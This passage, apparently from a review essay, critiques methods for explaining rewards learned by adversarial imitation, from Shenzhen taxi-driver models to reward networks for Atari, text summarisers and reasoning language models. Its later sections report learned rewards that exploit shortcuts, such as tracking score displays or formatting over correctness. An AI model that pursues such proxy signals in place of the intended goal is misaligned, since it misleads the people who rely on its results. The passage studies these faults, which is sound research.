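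Both networks are small convolutional networks, which slide small filters across a map and so can recognise a local pattern wherever it occurs. The policy network has three layers of 3 × 3 filters, followed by three ordinary layers with 120, 84 and 10 units. Pan and colleagues don't explain why there are ten outputs for nine actions. In *TrajGAIL*, a related model of the same taxis, Zhang, Li and colleagues count ending the search as a tenth action, and the extra output may have the same meaning here. The reward network has the same convolutional layers but also takes in the action, and it outputs a single number.

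Pan and colleagues don't report how well the trained policy network predicts real turns, and they don't make clear whether it imitates one driver or many. This is a serious gap because plain GAIL had no clear advantage over behaviour cloning when Zhang and colleagues tested both on Shenzhen drivers.

### SpatialAM: the situation that makes a turn most likely

For a global explanation, Pan and colleagues adapted activation maximisation, a method from image recognition. Given a network that recognises geese, activation maximisation searches for the picture that the network scores highest as a goose. In the taxi model, it searches for the traffic maps that maximise the probability of one action, such as going northeast.

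SpatialAM, their version of the method, works as follows.

1. The program fixes a location, enters its coordinates and its distances to the 23 places, and sets all other inputs to zero.
2. It runs the policy network on this input and reads off the probability of the chosen action.
3. It calculates how a small change in each input would affect the objective, and moves every input a little in the direction that raises it. This is gradient ascent, the procedure that normally trains a network's weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the input changes.
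4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the objective stops rising.

If the objective is the probability alone, the search ends in maps that look nothing like a city. SpatialAM therefore adds a penalty for distance from the average observation:

$$O^* = \arg\max_{O}\;\Big\{\pi(a|O) - \lambda\,\text{Dist}(O,\bar{O})\Big\}$$

Here $O$ is the set of input maps, $\bar{O}$ is the average of all recorded observations at that location, and Dist is the mean squared difference between the two. Pan and colleagues call the negative of this distance "realness". A larger weight $\lambda$ keeps the result closer to the average.

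In their example, the action is going northeast:

| Input to the policy network | Probability of going northeast |
|---|---|
| A real situation | 0.30 |
| Activation maximisation with no penalty | 0.98 |
| Activation maximisation with a penalty on large values (L2) | 0.42 |
| SpatialAM | 0.41 |

The unpenalised search found an input that the network classifies with near certainty, but the input's map of traffic volume did not resemble real traffic. Penalising large values didn't produce a believable map either. SpatialAM produced a map that looks much more like the real one, but lost most of the gain in probability.

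Raising $\lambda$ lowers the probability and brings the maps closer to the average. Pan and colleagues tried values from 1 to 100 and chose 98, at which the probability levelled off at 0.41 and the distance fell below 0.005. The small distance, which they treat as a sign of realism, follows from the choice of $\lambda$. The average map has a distance of zero and a probability of at least zero, so any map that scores higher than it on the objective with a probability of 0.41 must have a distance of at most 0.41/98, or about 0.004.

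Pan and colleagues introduced the penalty to preserve spatial autocorrelation, the tendency of neighbouring cells to have similar values. But the mean squared difference compares the maps cell by cell, regardless of where the cells are. If the search raises the number of pick-ups by the same amount in four cells, the penalty is the same whether those cells form a block around a market or lie in the four corners of the map. Any clustering in the result has to come from the average map or from the network's filters.

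An average can also be unrealistic. If a market has 20 pick-ups per time slot in the evening and none in the morning, its average is 10, and both real levels count as less realistic than 10, which may never occur. A nearly empty city also seems to count as about as realistic as SpatialAM's maps. The two comparison methods penalise every value that differs from zero, so with a weight of 98 their best input is almost blank. Yet Pan and colleagues report that all three methods reach similarly high realness at this weight.

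The pull towards the average also makes the maps ambiguous. If the generated map shows many pick-ups around a market, the network may respond to them, or the market may be busy on an average day. Subtracting the average map would distinguish these explanations, but the published figures show only the generated maps.

For every action, the network gave SpatialAM's map a higher probability than it gave any real situation. The difference averaged 0.29 and ranged from 0.11 to 0.39. Pan and colleagues present this as a strength. It does show that the search works, but it also means that the maps describe situations that produce a stronger response from the network than any in three months of records.

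### SpatialRISE: the parts of the map that matter

For local explanations, Pan and colleagues adapted RISE, a method that finds the important parts of a picture by hiding random parts of it. It needs only the network's outputs, not its internal workings. An area receives a high score if the probability of an action stays high whenever that area is visible.

Suppose the map has three regions, A, B and C, and three masks each leave two of them visible.

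| Visible regions | Probability of going northeast |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.38 |
| A and C | 0.36 |
| B and C | 0.12 |

A is visible in two of these cases, and the average probability of going northeast in them is (0.38 + 0.36)/2 = 0.37. The same average is (0.38 + 0.12)/2 = 0.25 for B and (0.36 + 0.12)/2 = 0.24 for C. The network's preference for going northeast evidently depends on A.

The general formula does the same with many masks:

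$$\text{importance}_i \approx \frac{1}{N\,\bar{m}}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\pi(a\,|\,O\odot m_k)\;m_{k,i}$$

where $m_{k,i}$ is the share of cell $i$'s value that mask $k$ lets through, $\odot$ multiplies the maps and the mask cell by cell, $N$ is the number of masks (3,000 in the study) and $\bar{m}$ is the average mask value. In the example, $N\bar{m}$ is 3 × 2/3 = 2, which is why each sum is divided by two.

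If a program hides each region at random, independently of the others, a region with no effect will score close to the average probability over all masks, not zero. Only the differences between regions are informative. The published maps run from 0 to 1, so Pan and colleagues probably rescaled the scores, which can make a small difference look large.

Ordinary RISE makes smooth masks that don't depend on the layout of the city. SpatialRISE first groups the cells with the Getis-Ord statistic, which measures whether high or low values cluster around a cell more than they would by chance. A cell whose statistic is large enough joins a neighbouring cluster of the same kind, high or low, or starts a new one. All other cells stay on their own. The program then keeps or covers each cluster as a whole, though the amount varies between cells. A kept cell retains 70% to 100% of its value, and a covered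 cell retains at most 30%.

The thresholds for clustering are low. The Getis-Ord statistic is a z-score, and statisticians usually require an absolute value of about 2 to call something a cluster. Pan and colleagues used 0.8 for pick-ups, 0.75 for traffic volume, 0.45 for speed and 0.5 for waiting time. In a map of random noise, about 42% of cells would pass the pick-up threshold and about 65% would pass the speed threshold. Some of the clusters are clearly meaningful, since two in the pick-up map coincide with Longhua Market and the Dalang business centre, but the speed clusters are more doubtful.

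Pan and colleagues compared SpatialRISE with three alternatives by looking at the maps. Ordinary RISE produced large areas that didn't match the two districts. Masks that hid each cell independently produced only noise, which the researchers attribute to the network's insensitivity to single cells. Masks that treated every cell in a cluster alike found the districts but gave no detail within them. SpatialRISE found the districts and gave detail within them, which the researchers count as its main advantage. But if the network's output hardly changes when a single cell is hidden, it should change even less with the small variations within a cluster. Much of the extra detail may therefore be random.

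They also measured how far the probability of the action fell when they covered the region with the highest importance in each of the four traffic maps. They then replaced one or more of these regions with others and recorded the largest fall. Covering the top region in all four maps lowered the probability most. Because the comparison used the most damaging alternatives, this is decent evidence that SpatialRISE finds regions that affect the network's output.

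However, the test covers regions in much the same way as the procedure that produced the scores, so it partly checks the method against itself. Pan and colleagues don't say whether they matched the regions for size, and covering a larger region removes more information. They also didn't run the test on the three alternatives, so it can't show that SpatialRISE is better than ordinary RISE.

### Three findings about drivers

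For the case study, Pan and colleagues chose one direction at each of two locations, northeast at the first and southwest at the second. They used SpatialAM to generate the maps that make each direction most probable, and SpatialRISE to mark the important regions in those maps.

The researchers concluded that drivers prefer areas with many pick-ups. At the first location, the generated map has many pick-ups to the northeast, around Longhua Market, and the importance map marks the same area. The maps cover 6:50 to 6:55 p.m., so they suggest that the driver heads for the market's evening customers. They report a similar pattern at the second location.

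They also concluded that drivers avoid heavy traffic and long waiting times. Traffic and waiting times are both high southeast of the first location, around Shenzhen North Railway Station, and the importance maps highlight that area too. According to Pan and colleagues, the driver goes northeast to avoid congestion near the station. They again found a similar pattern at the second location.

The last conclusion, that drivers do not prefer areas with fast traffic, surprised the researchers, since fast traffic would normally seem attractive. At the first location, traffic is fast to the southwest and the importance map marks that area as important, but the most probable direction is northeast. Pan and colleagues suggest that fast traffic indicates highways and expressways, where nobody waits at the kerb for a taxi.

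### What the maps can support

Two locations out of 1,934 are a very small basis for general statements about taxi drivers. The basis for statements about traffic speed is even smaller, because Pan and colleagues describe that pattern at only one location and for one direction. They don't say how they chose the locations or whether the maps for others looked different. In Zhang and colleagues' linear model, one driver's preference for fast roads reversed between the east and the west of the city, so a conclusion about speed from one location may hold only there.

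The importance maps also explain decisions that no driver made, because Pan and colleagues applied SpatialRISE to the artificial maps from SpatialAM. They promise to show what a driver considers when making a particular decision. To do that, they could have applied SpatialRISE to the maps from a time and place where a driver actually turned northeast, which would also have avoided the doubts about how real the maps were.

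Moreover, covering a region multiplies its values by a number near zero, and zero is an ordinary input to the network, not a marker for missing information. Zero pick-ups means that nobody is taking a taxi there, and zero speed means that traffic has stopped. So when SpatialRISE marks the fast area in the southwest as important, the score is based on comparing fast traffic with almost no movement. A driver who likes moderate speeds but has nothing against fast ones could produce the same result.

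The scores also concern only one action. If covering the southwest makes going northeast less probable, some other action must become more probable, but that could be staying put or going west rather than going southwest. To support the claim that drivers avoid fast areas, Pan and colleagues would have to show that the probability of going southwest falls as the speed there rises.

The names of the inputs are also ambiguous. Pan and colleagues interpret high traffic volume and long waiting times near the station as signs of traffic jams. But Zhang and colleagues, who use the same records and list the same statistics, define traffic volume as the average number of taxis in a cell and waiting time as the average time a taxi stays there. If xGAIL uses the same definitions, high values at a railway station may describe a long queue at the taxi rank, and a driver would then avoid the station because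 of competition, not congestion. A planner would respond to congestion by changing the roads, but to competition by telling drivers how long the queue is.

The explanation of the speed finding is an even weaker inference, because the network has no input for pedestrians or road types, and its maps don't distinguish a highway without customers from a clear, wide avenue. Zhang and colleagues gave similar explanations for opposite preferences, suggesting that a driver seeks fast roads in the east to avoid traffic and slow roads in the west to find more passengers. Both explanations are plausible, but that adds little support if either preference can be explained after the fact.

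Pan and colleagues didn't ask any drivers whether they avoid fast roads, and they didn't check the claim against the records. The check would be fairly simple and wouldn't need a neural network. Using the code and data they published, a researcher could take all visits to the first location at a similar time of day and compare how often drivers turned southwest when traffic there was fast and when it was slow.

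### What the network cannot see

The policy network's input describes the cab's surroundings at one moment. The model makes the Markov assumption that, given the current state, earlier states don't affect the decision. If two drivers are in the same cell at the same time, the model gives them the same action probabilities, even if one has just arrived from the airport and the other has been circling the area for an hour.

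Zhang and colleagues present evidence against this assumption in their TrajGAIL study. They collected all of one driver's searches that passed through a certain cell at ten in the morning and grouped them by where the driver had come from. The distribution over the eight directions varied considerably between groups. The comparison fixes only the place and the hour, so differences in traffic between days could explain some of the variation.

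A larger experiment supports the same conclusion. For 50 randomly chosen drivers, the researchers compared plain GAIL with versions that also receive the previous 15, 30 or 45 steps. They also tested TrajGAIL, which uses a transformer, a network that can use every earlier step of a search. On average, 76.7% of the route distance in TrajGAIL's simulated searches matched the drivers' real searches. Plain GAIL performed worst of all the models, 46.6 percentage points below TrajGAIL. The GAIL versions share the same network structure, and their fit improved as the history grew longer, so the transformer alone is unlikely to be responsible for the gain.

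Searches average 11 steps, or 55 minutes, and more than 90% have fewer than 23 steps. The benefit of a 45-step history must therefore come from a few long searches, or from giving the model the whole search so far. The history also shows how long the driver has been searching, which helps predict when the search will end and may account for part of the gain. On public transport trips, where travellers change vehicles only about once, the gap between plain GAIL and TrajGAIL was much smaller, at 11.7 points.

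History can stand in for facts that the state leaves out, so these results don't prove that drivers base their decisions on memories. For example, a grid cell is a kilometre wide, so a cab that enters it from the west is probably on an eastbound carriageway, where continuing east is easiest. If the state included the cab's heading and street, the past might matter less. But xGAIL's input also lacks these facts, so its explanations have the same problem either way.

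An explanation can only assign importance to the network's inputs. When a relevant fact is missing from them, the network will use whatever is correlated with it, and the importance map will mark the substitute. This could also explain the speed finding. Suppose that when the highway to the southwest is fast, more cabs reach the first location from that direction. They continue northeast because they have just searched the southwest, or because turning round is awkward. A network without memory has no record of where the cabs came from, but it does have the traffic speed to the southwest and could use that instead. The importance map would then be correct about the network, even though the drivers didn't consider speed when they chose to go northeast.

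The driver's circumstances are missing as well. The driver profile in cGAIL contains the distance from home, the time relative to the driver's usual working hours, and how often the driver has visited the area. To make the networks use this profile, training teaches the discriminator to reject real choices paired with the wrong driver's profile or the wrong place, as well as the policy's imitations. In places where the target driver had five records or fewer, cGAIL's error was about 25% lower than plain GAIL's.

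In xGAIL, by contrast, a driver who goes northeast at 6:50 p.m. because home is that way would appear to be attracted by the market. It is harder to say how common such cases are. cGAIL also learns from many drivers at once, so its better fit doesn't show how much the profiles contribute. *Group Effect Enhanced Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning for Individual Travel Behavior Modeling* even states that cGAIL did not consistently outperform plain GAIL, because the added information was sometimes misleading.

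Finally, drivers' behavior changes over time. *Making Sense of Human-generated Spatial-temporal Data from Urban Environment* (Pan, 2021), a dissertation that also contains the xGAIL study, followed more than 2,000 Shenzhen drivers in each of two daily shifts from July to December 2016. For each three-week period, Pan estimated the advantage of each action from a driver's earnings, then measured whether the driver chose that action more often in the next period. Among drivers whose hourly earnings rose, the rank correlation between an action's advantage and the change in how often they chose it was 0.39, so they tended to do more of what had paid well. The correlation was −0.32 among drivers whose earnings fell and close to zero among those whose earnings were stable.

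A single policy network trained on July to September therefore averages over strategies that some drivers were changing during those months. The negative correlation also matters for using the findings as advice, which Pan and colleagues hope will improve drivers' livelihoods. Some drivers were moving towards choices that had earned them less, so advice based on an accurate description of their habits would include their mistakes.

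### Checks in other studies of taxi drivers

A study from another Chinese city partly supports the findings on pick-ups and traffic. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts* (2019) used a year of records from 5,000 taxi drivers in Hangzhou to learn a reward for searching on individual roads. Bus stations and hospitals, where demand is likely to be high, had the highest values. The busy downtown area had a fairly low value, which the researchers attribute to traffic, citing earlier work on successful drivers. The agreement is encouraging because the method and the city are different. But the traffic explanation is again an interpretation, and competition between taxis could also explain the low value.

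*A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* (Zhao and Liang, 2022) went further in checking an explanation, although it studied a different decision, the route that taxi drivers in Shanghai take to a known destination. Zhao and Liang chose AIRL because they considered GAIL unable to reveal routing preferences. To explain the reward network, they used SHAP, a method that divides a network's output among its inputs according to how much the output changes when each input is present or absent.

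Distance to the destination had by far the largest effect, with higher rewards for closer links. Main roads raised the reward and turns lowered it, left turns more than right turns. The result for turns is easier to believe than the one for speed in Shenzhen, because it fits what we already know about driving. Traffic in Shanghai drives on the right, so a left turn crosses the oncoming lane and usually takes longer.

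Zhao and Liang also fitted simpler models to the same trips. In two models of how drivers choose between complete routes, length mattered most. In a linear model of how they choose one road at a time, the factor with the most weight was whether a road was a "living street", a residential street where cars have to drive slowly. Zhao and Liang suggest that this input, like length, partly measures the cost of the journey. They may be right, but the difference shows that the ranking of factors can depend on the model and its inputs, even when the drivers are the same.

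The importance of distance in the AIRL model may also reflect the training process more than drivers' preferences. When Zhao and Liang removed all information about the destination, the simulated cabs often drove in circles, and one measure of error rose from 0.23 to 0.83. They infer that this information guides the program's exploration. A reward for getting closer to the destination is also a standard form of potential shaping, so its size doesn't necessarily reflect how much a driver minds each extra kilometre.

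They had no records from before and after a change in the road network, so when they closed a road in the model, they could judge the predicted detours only by whether the routes looked reasonable. Data from real closures would allow a much stronger test, because predictions based on an explanation could be compared with the routes drivers actually took.

Interviews could help too, though drivers may not know why they turn where they do. In *STM-GAIL*, a 2023 model of taxi drivers' searches, Zhang, Li and colleagues assume that such strategies are usually implicit even to the people who follow them. So a driver's denial alone would not refute the speed finding. But drivers can say whether the area southwest of the first location is a highway, whether taxis queue at the station, and which way they go home, and these facts would help decide between the competing explanations.

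## Experiments in which the true reward is known

When the demonstrator is a program, the researcher usually chose its reward and can check an explanation against it. This is possible in gridworlds, video games and medical simulations, such as one of sepsis treatment, and for language models trained on problems with a right answer. A Shenzhen taxi driver's true reward is unknown, so an explanation such as "drivers don't seek out fast roads" can't be checked this way.

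Suppose a simulated cab earns a reward of 1 only for reaching the station, and an importance map suggests that a reward network trained on records of its driving responds to speed. Either the map is wrong about the network, or the network has learned the wrong reward. A researcher can test this by giving the network situations in which the cab drives fast but is far from the station. If the scores rise with speed, the map is right and the network has learned the wrong reward. If the records came from a human driver, the same experiment could confirm the map but could not show that the learned reward was wrong, because the driver might enjoy speed.

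These tests are easier than the real problem because a program's reward often has only one or two terms, and a trained program follows it more consistently than a person would. Passing them doesn't guarantee that an explanation method will work for taxi drivers, though a method that fails them probably won't.

### A reward for making the goal disappear

Michaud and colleagues examined reward networks for simple gridworlds and Atari games. They recorded transitions from an expert policy, labelled each with its true reward, and fitted the networks to these labels by regression. This should give more accurate rewards than inferring them from human behaviour. It also removes the ambiguity of potential shaping on the recorded transitions, because each label fixes the network's output. The networks weren't trained adversarially, so the study can't show how GAIL or AIRL rewards go wrong, but it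 does show whether explanation methods can find an error under favourable conditions.

For the gridworlds, the researchers used gradient saliency, which takes the derivative of the reward with respect to each input pixel. A large derivative means a slight change in that pixel's brightness would noticeably change the reward. For Atari, they used occlusion maps, which are made by blurring one region of the picture at a time and recording how much the predicted reward changes. Blurring suits pictures in which the relevant objects cover many pixels, because changing a single pixel may have no effect. They also tried several more elaborate methods, including Shapley values, but these performed poorly.

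Both kinds of map show which parts of the input a network is sensitive to, but not what rule it follows. Michaud and colleagues therefore used the maps to form hypotheses, then tested them on hand-made inputs, including situations that cannot occur in the environment.

One gridworld was an 11 × 11 greyscale image with a goal block in either the top left or the bottom right corner, chosen at random. The agent received a reward of 1 when it moved onto the goal and 0 otherwise. The reward network received the images from before and after each move. Calculating the true reward requires both, because the agent hides the goal when it stands on it. The earlier image shows where the goal is, and the later one shows whether the agent has reached it.

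The gradient maps showed that the network responded mainly to the later picture, so it was probably not using the true rule. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it was instead outputting 0 if a goal was visible after the move and 1 if not. Tests with hand-made inputs supported this guess.

| Hand-made transition | True reward | Network's output |
|---|---|---|
| There is no goal anywhere | 0 | Close to 1 |
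| There are two goals, and the agent reaches one | 1 | Close to 0 |
| There are many goals, and the agent reaches one | 1 | Strongly negative |

During training, a goal disappeared only when the agent covered it, so both rules gave the same reward on every recorded transition. More recordings from the same gridworld would not have revealed the difference. The researchers noticed the problem only because the gradient maps conflicted with the true rule, so the maps would not have been enough for someone who didn't know that rule.

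They then placed goals in both corners permanently. The network now gave rewards of about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly negative rewards otherwise, whereas the true rewards were 1 and 0. Policies trained on the learned reward still did almost as well as policies trained on the true one, evidently because reaching a goal scored higher than not reaching one. The faulty rule would matter in a gridworld with an object that removes all the goals. An agent trained on the learned reward would head for that object and earn nothing under the true reward.

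### Reading the score in Seaquest

In the Atari experiments, the true reward was 1 whenever the player scored a point. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of blocks, the occlusion maps mostly marked the ball, as one would hope. In Seaquest, a submarine game, they marked the score display more consistently than any other region.

The difference comes from when each game updates its displayed score. Seaquest updates it in the same step as the reward, so a network can predict the reward by detecting any change in the score's pixels, without recognising a submarine or even a digit. Breakout updates it one step later, which is too late for the network to use the change to predict the reward.

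When Michaud and colleagues removed the score display, the Breakout network's outputs stayed the same and the Seaquest network's became much noisier. The maps had correctly indicated which network depended on the display. The researchers then trained policies on the true and the learned rewards, with and without the display, and measured how many points each policy earned.

| Game | Trained on the true reward | Trained on the learned reward | Learned as a share of true |
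|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout, score removed | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest, score shown | 1,746.0 | 712.0 | 41% |
| Seaquest, score removed | 934.0 | 540.0 | 58% |

The maps clearly failed to predict which policies would suffer from removing the display. They suggested that the learned reward would be harmed most in Seaquest. As a share of the return from training on the true reward, the return from training on the learned reward rose in Seaquest without the display and fell slightly in Breakout, even though the learned reward's outputs in Breakout had not changed. The exact shares may not mean much, because the published table gives no variation between training runs, and removing the display also nearly halved the Seaquest return under the true reward. A sensible-looking map did not guarantee a good reward either, since the policy trained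 on the learned reward in Breakout earned less than 40% of the points it could have.

Behaviour depends on how options compare, so rescaling or potential shaping can change every output of the reward function without changing behaviour. By contrast, if the two best options score 1.00 and 0.99, swapping their scores changes each output by only 0.01 but makes the agent choose differently. An occlusion map therefore highlights large, harmless changes and barely shows small, harmful ones. Michaud and colleagues suggest the EPIC distance as a starting point for better methods.

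### Explaining an AIRL reward with alternative trajectories

Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, studied a reward learned by AIRL. Each of their explanations shows two short pieces of behaviour and the reward network's average score for each. In their illustration, a car scores 4 for driving straight ahead and 2 for swerving towards the other lane. A viewer might conclude that the network penalises either swerving or getting close to the other lane, and more pairs could help decide which.

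Formally, a counterfactual trajectory explanation is

$$\{(t_{org},\,\bar r_{org}),\;(t_{cf},\,\bar r_{cf})\}$$

where $t_{org}$ is part of a recorded trajectory and $t_{cf}$ is an alternative that starts in the same state but continues with different actions. The averages $\bar r_{org}$ and $\bar r_{cf}$ are the learned rewards per step. Since a program produces the alternative by acting in the environment, it can't contain impossible situations, as the hand-made gridworld pictures did.

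Most alternatives would make poor explanations, so Wehner and colleagues score each pair on six criteria.

- **Validity:** the two average rewards should differ as much as possible.
- **Proximity:** the agent's positions, its actions and the objects around it should be similar in the two pieces.
- **Diversity:** the pair should differ from earlier ones in length, starting time and whether the alternative scores higher or lower than the original.
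- **State importance:** the pair should start in a state where the policy strongly favours some actions over others.
- **Realisticness:** a policy trained on the learned reward should be likely to produce the alternative. The researchers measure this by how far the alternative's average reward exceeds the original's.
- **Sparsity:** both pieces should be short.

The pair's quality value is a weighted sum of the six measures. Under the realisticness measure, lower-scoring alternatives count as less realistic. This disfavours obvious mistakes, even though they may show most clearly what a network penalises.

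The researchers find good pairs with a version of Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play board games.

1. The program picks a state in the recorded trajectory as the starting point.
2. It tries a sequence of actions from there, favouring actions that did well in earlier trials or that it has rarely tried. It completes the sequence with random actions, with a 35% chance of stopping at each step.
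3. It calculates the quality value of the resulting pair and updates its estimates for the actions that led to it.
4. After ten trials, it commits to the action with the best estimate, moves to the next state and repeats the trials until the alternative ends.
5. It does the same for every other starting point and keeps the best pair overall.

The test environment was a gridworld representing a burning building, with seven people to rescue and a fire extinguisher. The true reward was 10 for each rescue and 1 for each step spent using the extinguisher. Wehner and colleagues trained a policy on this reward, recorded 1,000 of its trajectories and used AIRL to learn a reward from them.

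To measure how informative the explanations were, the researchers used a neural network in place of a human reader. Its input for each piece of behaviour was 46 hand-made features, such as the number of people rescued and the average distance to the extinguisher. They trained it on 800 explanations to predict the average learned reward of a piece and the difference in that reward between the two pieces in a pair. They compared its predictions with the reward network's scores on new pairs.

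The correlation was at most 0.60, so the predictions accounted for at most about 36% of the variance in the scores. Tree search produced the most informative explanations. A faster method, which deviates from the recorded trajectory three times and then follows the policy, did significantly worse, and random alternatives did much worse. The pairs clearly contain usable information about the reward, but someone who learned as much from them as this network did would still often misjudge new behaviour. Wehner and colleagues attribute this partly to the limited number of examples and features, and partly to the reward itself, which often gave different scores to apparently similar situations.

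A person might do better or worse than the network. Few people would study 800 pairs, and a network can weigh 46 features at once, but a person might notice something that none of the features captures. The network also has a head start because researchers who knew what mattered in the building wrote its features. The criteria that help a network may not help people. Greater weight on validity was associated with more informative explanations. Greater weight on sparsity hardly helped, but a human reader may well need short examples.

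The three experiments compared ways of choosing the alternatives. None tested whether a network learns more from pairs than from the same number of unrelated pieces of behaviour, so the benefit of the contrast remains uncertain. The tree search's alternatives averaged only 2.8 steps, in an environment where each run lasts 75. Such short pieces can show the reward for stepping towards someone but reveal little about the reward for a longer plan.

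Potential shaping can also distort comparisons between short pieces, because the two pieces start in the same state but can end in different ones. If the learned reward contains any shaping, part of the difference between their scores may come from the potentials of the final states rather than from anything the demonstrator was rewarded for.

Wehner and colleagues knew the true reward but used it only to create the demonstrations. The correlation of 0.60 is between the stand-in's predictions and the learned reward, so it doesn't show whether the network captured the demonstrator's goals. A next step would be to find pairs in which the learned reward is higher for the piece with fewer rescues, and to test whether readers who see the explanations notice the error. The study covered only one learned reward in one environment, so running this test on several rewards of varying quality would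 be even more informative.

### An AIRL account of a text summariser

In *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning Models via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour (2022) used AIRL to explain a neural network that summarises news articles. Each word the network writes is an action. They had trained this "expert" with a reward based on ROUGE, a family of scores for the overlap between a summary and one written by a person. ROUGE-1, for instance, counts the single words the two summaries have in common.

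They then trained a second network of the same design, the "novice", to imitate the expert through AIRL. After training, they ran the expert's summaries through the discriminator and recorded the reward for each word. They compared these rewards with properties of the words using normalised mutual information, which is 0 if two quantities are independent and 1 if each determines the other. The score was 0.42 for a word's frequency in the expert's summaries, 0.24 for its number of letters and 0.20 for its part of speech.

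From these scores and the average reward for each part of speech, Xie and colleagues concluded that word length influences the expert's decisions more than part of speech does. They also concluded that the expert prefers pronouns to nouns and most prefers possessive wh-pronouns, a category that contains only the word "whose" in the tag set they used.

The novice's results make these conclusions doubtful. The novice, a policy trained on the discriminator's reward, had a ROUGE-1 score of 14.21, only a third of the expert's 42.80. Xie and colleagues regard this as normal for AIRL and as evidence that their framework works. But either the reward lacked much of what made the expert's summaries good, or training failed to make use of the reward. The first would directly undermine the explanation.

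The second would undermine it too, because a discriminator learns to separate the expert from the novice it is trained against, so the finding could be about the novice's mistakes. For example, if a weak novice rarely writes "whose", that word will reliably indicate the expert and receive a high reward, even if the expert uses it no more often than a journalist would.

Mutual information doesn't show whether frequent words receive high or low rewards. In a finite sample, it can also be well above zero for unrelated quantities, especially when they take many different values. Xie and colleagues don't report scores for randomly shuffled rewards, so the difference between 0.24 and 0.20 is weak evidence that word length matters more than part of speech, let alone that it drives the expert's choices.

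The researchers could have used the true reward for a more direct check. If the discriminator had recovered the expert's objective, its total reward for a summary should rise with the ROUGE score, but they don't report this comparison. ROUGE has no term for word length or part of speech, but a preference for pronouns could still arise as a by-product, since common words are likely to appear in almost any human summary. An explanation that says only that the model prefers pronouns would then miss the objective that produced this preference.

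### Learned rewards for language models that reason

Since 2025, several groups have used adversarial imitation to train language models that write out their reasoning before answering. The demonstrations are good answers or worked solutions, and the discriminator is itself a language model. The groups aim to train models on tasks such as scientific writing, where no program can check the result. But they also test their methods on mathematics and coding problems, where the true reward is known because a program can check the answers.

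In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) tested their learned reward on a puzzle in which the model must combine four numbers to make 24. A model trained with this reward solved 54.4% of the puzzles, compared with 57.7% for one trained with a program that checked the answers and 40.7% for one that only imitated the demonstrations. On harder mathematics problems, their largest model scored 57.5% with the learned reward and 66.2% with the checker.

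In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) trained models to multiply four-digit numbers, write arithmetic expressions in code and derive chemical formulas, using only a judge that learned to tell reference answers from the model's own. With large enough judges and enough training, these models matched or surpassed models trained on true correctness.

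These results show that adversarial rewards can be good enough to train on, a much stronger result than the one for the summariser's novice. The rewards are no easier to interpret, though, because Bou and colleagues' judge gives each answer a single probability without reasons. Bou and colleagues also measured how closely the judge's scores followed the true error of the answers, which tests the reward more directly than the trained model's accuracy does. Even a close match would not show where the judge's ability came from. A large language model can already do some arithmetic, so its scores may partly reflect its earlier training rather than the reference answers.

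Cai and colleagues also observed the flat reward that theory predicts. As the model's answers approached the expert's, a discriminator that judged single answers could only guess. They replaced it with one that compares an expert answer with the model's and can declare a tie. This discriminator writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, but even fluent reasoning may not explain the verdict, because the verdict may not depend on it. The researchers list a more interpretable reward as future work.

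With any such reward, the discriminator may recognise the expert's style instead of the quality of the reasoning. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measured this on school mathematics problems with solutions written by people. When they trained the discriminator only to separate the expert's solutions from the model's, its reward correlated more with formatting (0.28) than with correctness (0.18). The model trained on this reward answered only 31% of the problems correctly.

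The researchers then changed the discriminator's training data. They labeled the model's solutions as expert examples if the final answer matched the expert's, and added expert solutions with deliberate errors to the non-expert examples. The reward's correlation with correctness rose to 0.54, its correlation with formatting fell to 0.11, and the model's accuracy rose to 56%. An explanation of the original reward should have revealed its dependence on formatting. Without known answers, however, it would have been hard to tell that this was a fault and not one of the expert's preferences.

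The remedy uses correctness during training, so the reward no longer comes purely from imitation. *AIRL-S* (2025) goes further and includes only solutions with correct final answers in its reference set. Its discriminator may still learn which individual steps are good, but its scoring correct solutions higher is not evidence that adversarial imitation can learn correctness unaided.

Fanconi and colleagues also tested whether their reward could locate the error in a solution. Their discriminator can score every token, a word or part of a word. They took correct solutions, changed one number or arithmetic sign in each, and looked for the largest drop in reward from one token to the next. For their best model, this drop was within one token of the error in 65.8% of cases, compared with about 12% by chance. They highlight a result of 86.1%, which is less impressive because it allows a distance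 of seven tokens, and chance alone would give 56%.

This is one of the few tests that check a local explanation of an adversarially learned reward against a known answer, and the result is encouraging. However, the discriminator was trained on the same kinds of planted errors (changed numbers and signs), so it may be worse at finding mistakes in reasoning. The evidence for mistakes that models made on their own consists of individual examples.

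The rewards that located errors most precisely were not the best for training. One model scored 85.8% on these problems when the discriminator gave a single reward at the end of each solution, but 38.4% when it gave one for every token. That model's token-level reward still located planted errors within one token in 47.6% of cases, well above chance. As with the Atari rewards, a reward network's usefulness for explanation has to be judged separately from its usefulness for training a policy.

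### Recovering a known reward model

The most complete test of this kind is by Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026). In *IR³*, they took five published reward models (networks trained to predict which responses people prefer) and used each as the true reward to train a language model. They then tried to reconstruct the reward from the language model's responses alone. Their method is related to adversarial imitation but doesn't train two networks against each other.

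For each prompt, a new reward network received one response from the trained language model and four from the original version, and learned to pick out the trained model's. The original version stays fixed, so, unlike in GAIL, the difference between the two doesn't disappear during training. The reconstructed rewards ranked responses much as the true ones did, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.89. Beigi and colleagues also trained new language models on the reconstructed rewards. GPT-4 preferred these models' responses to those of the models trained on the true rewards in 46% to 49% of cases, where 50% would mean the two were equally good.

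To make the reconstructed reward readable, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Because the last layer of the reward network is linear, the reward can then be written, apart from a small reconstruction error, as a sum:

$$\hat R(x,\tau) = \sum_i \omega_i\, f_i(x,\tau) + c$$

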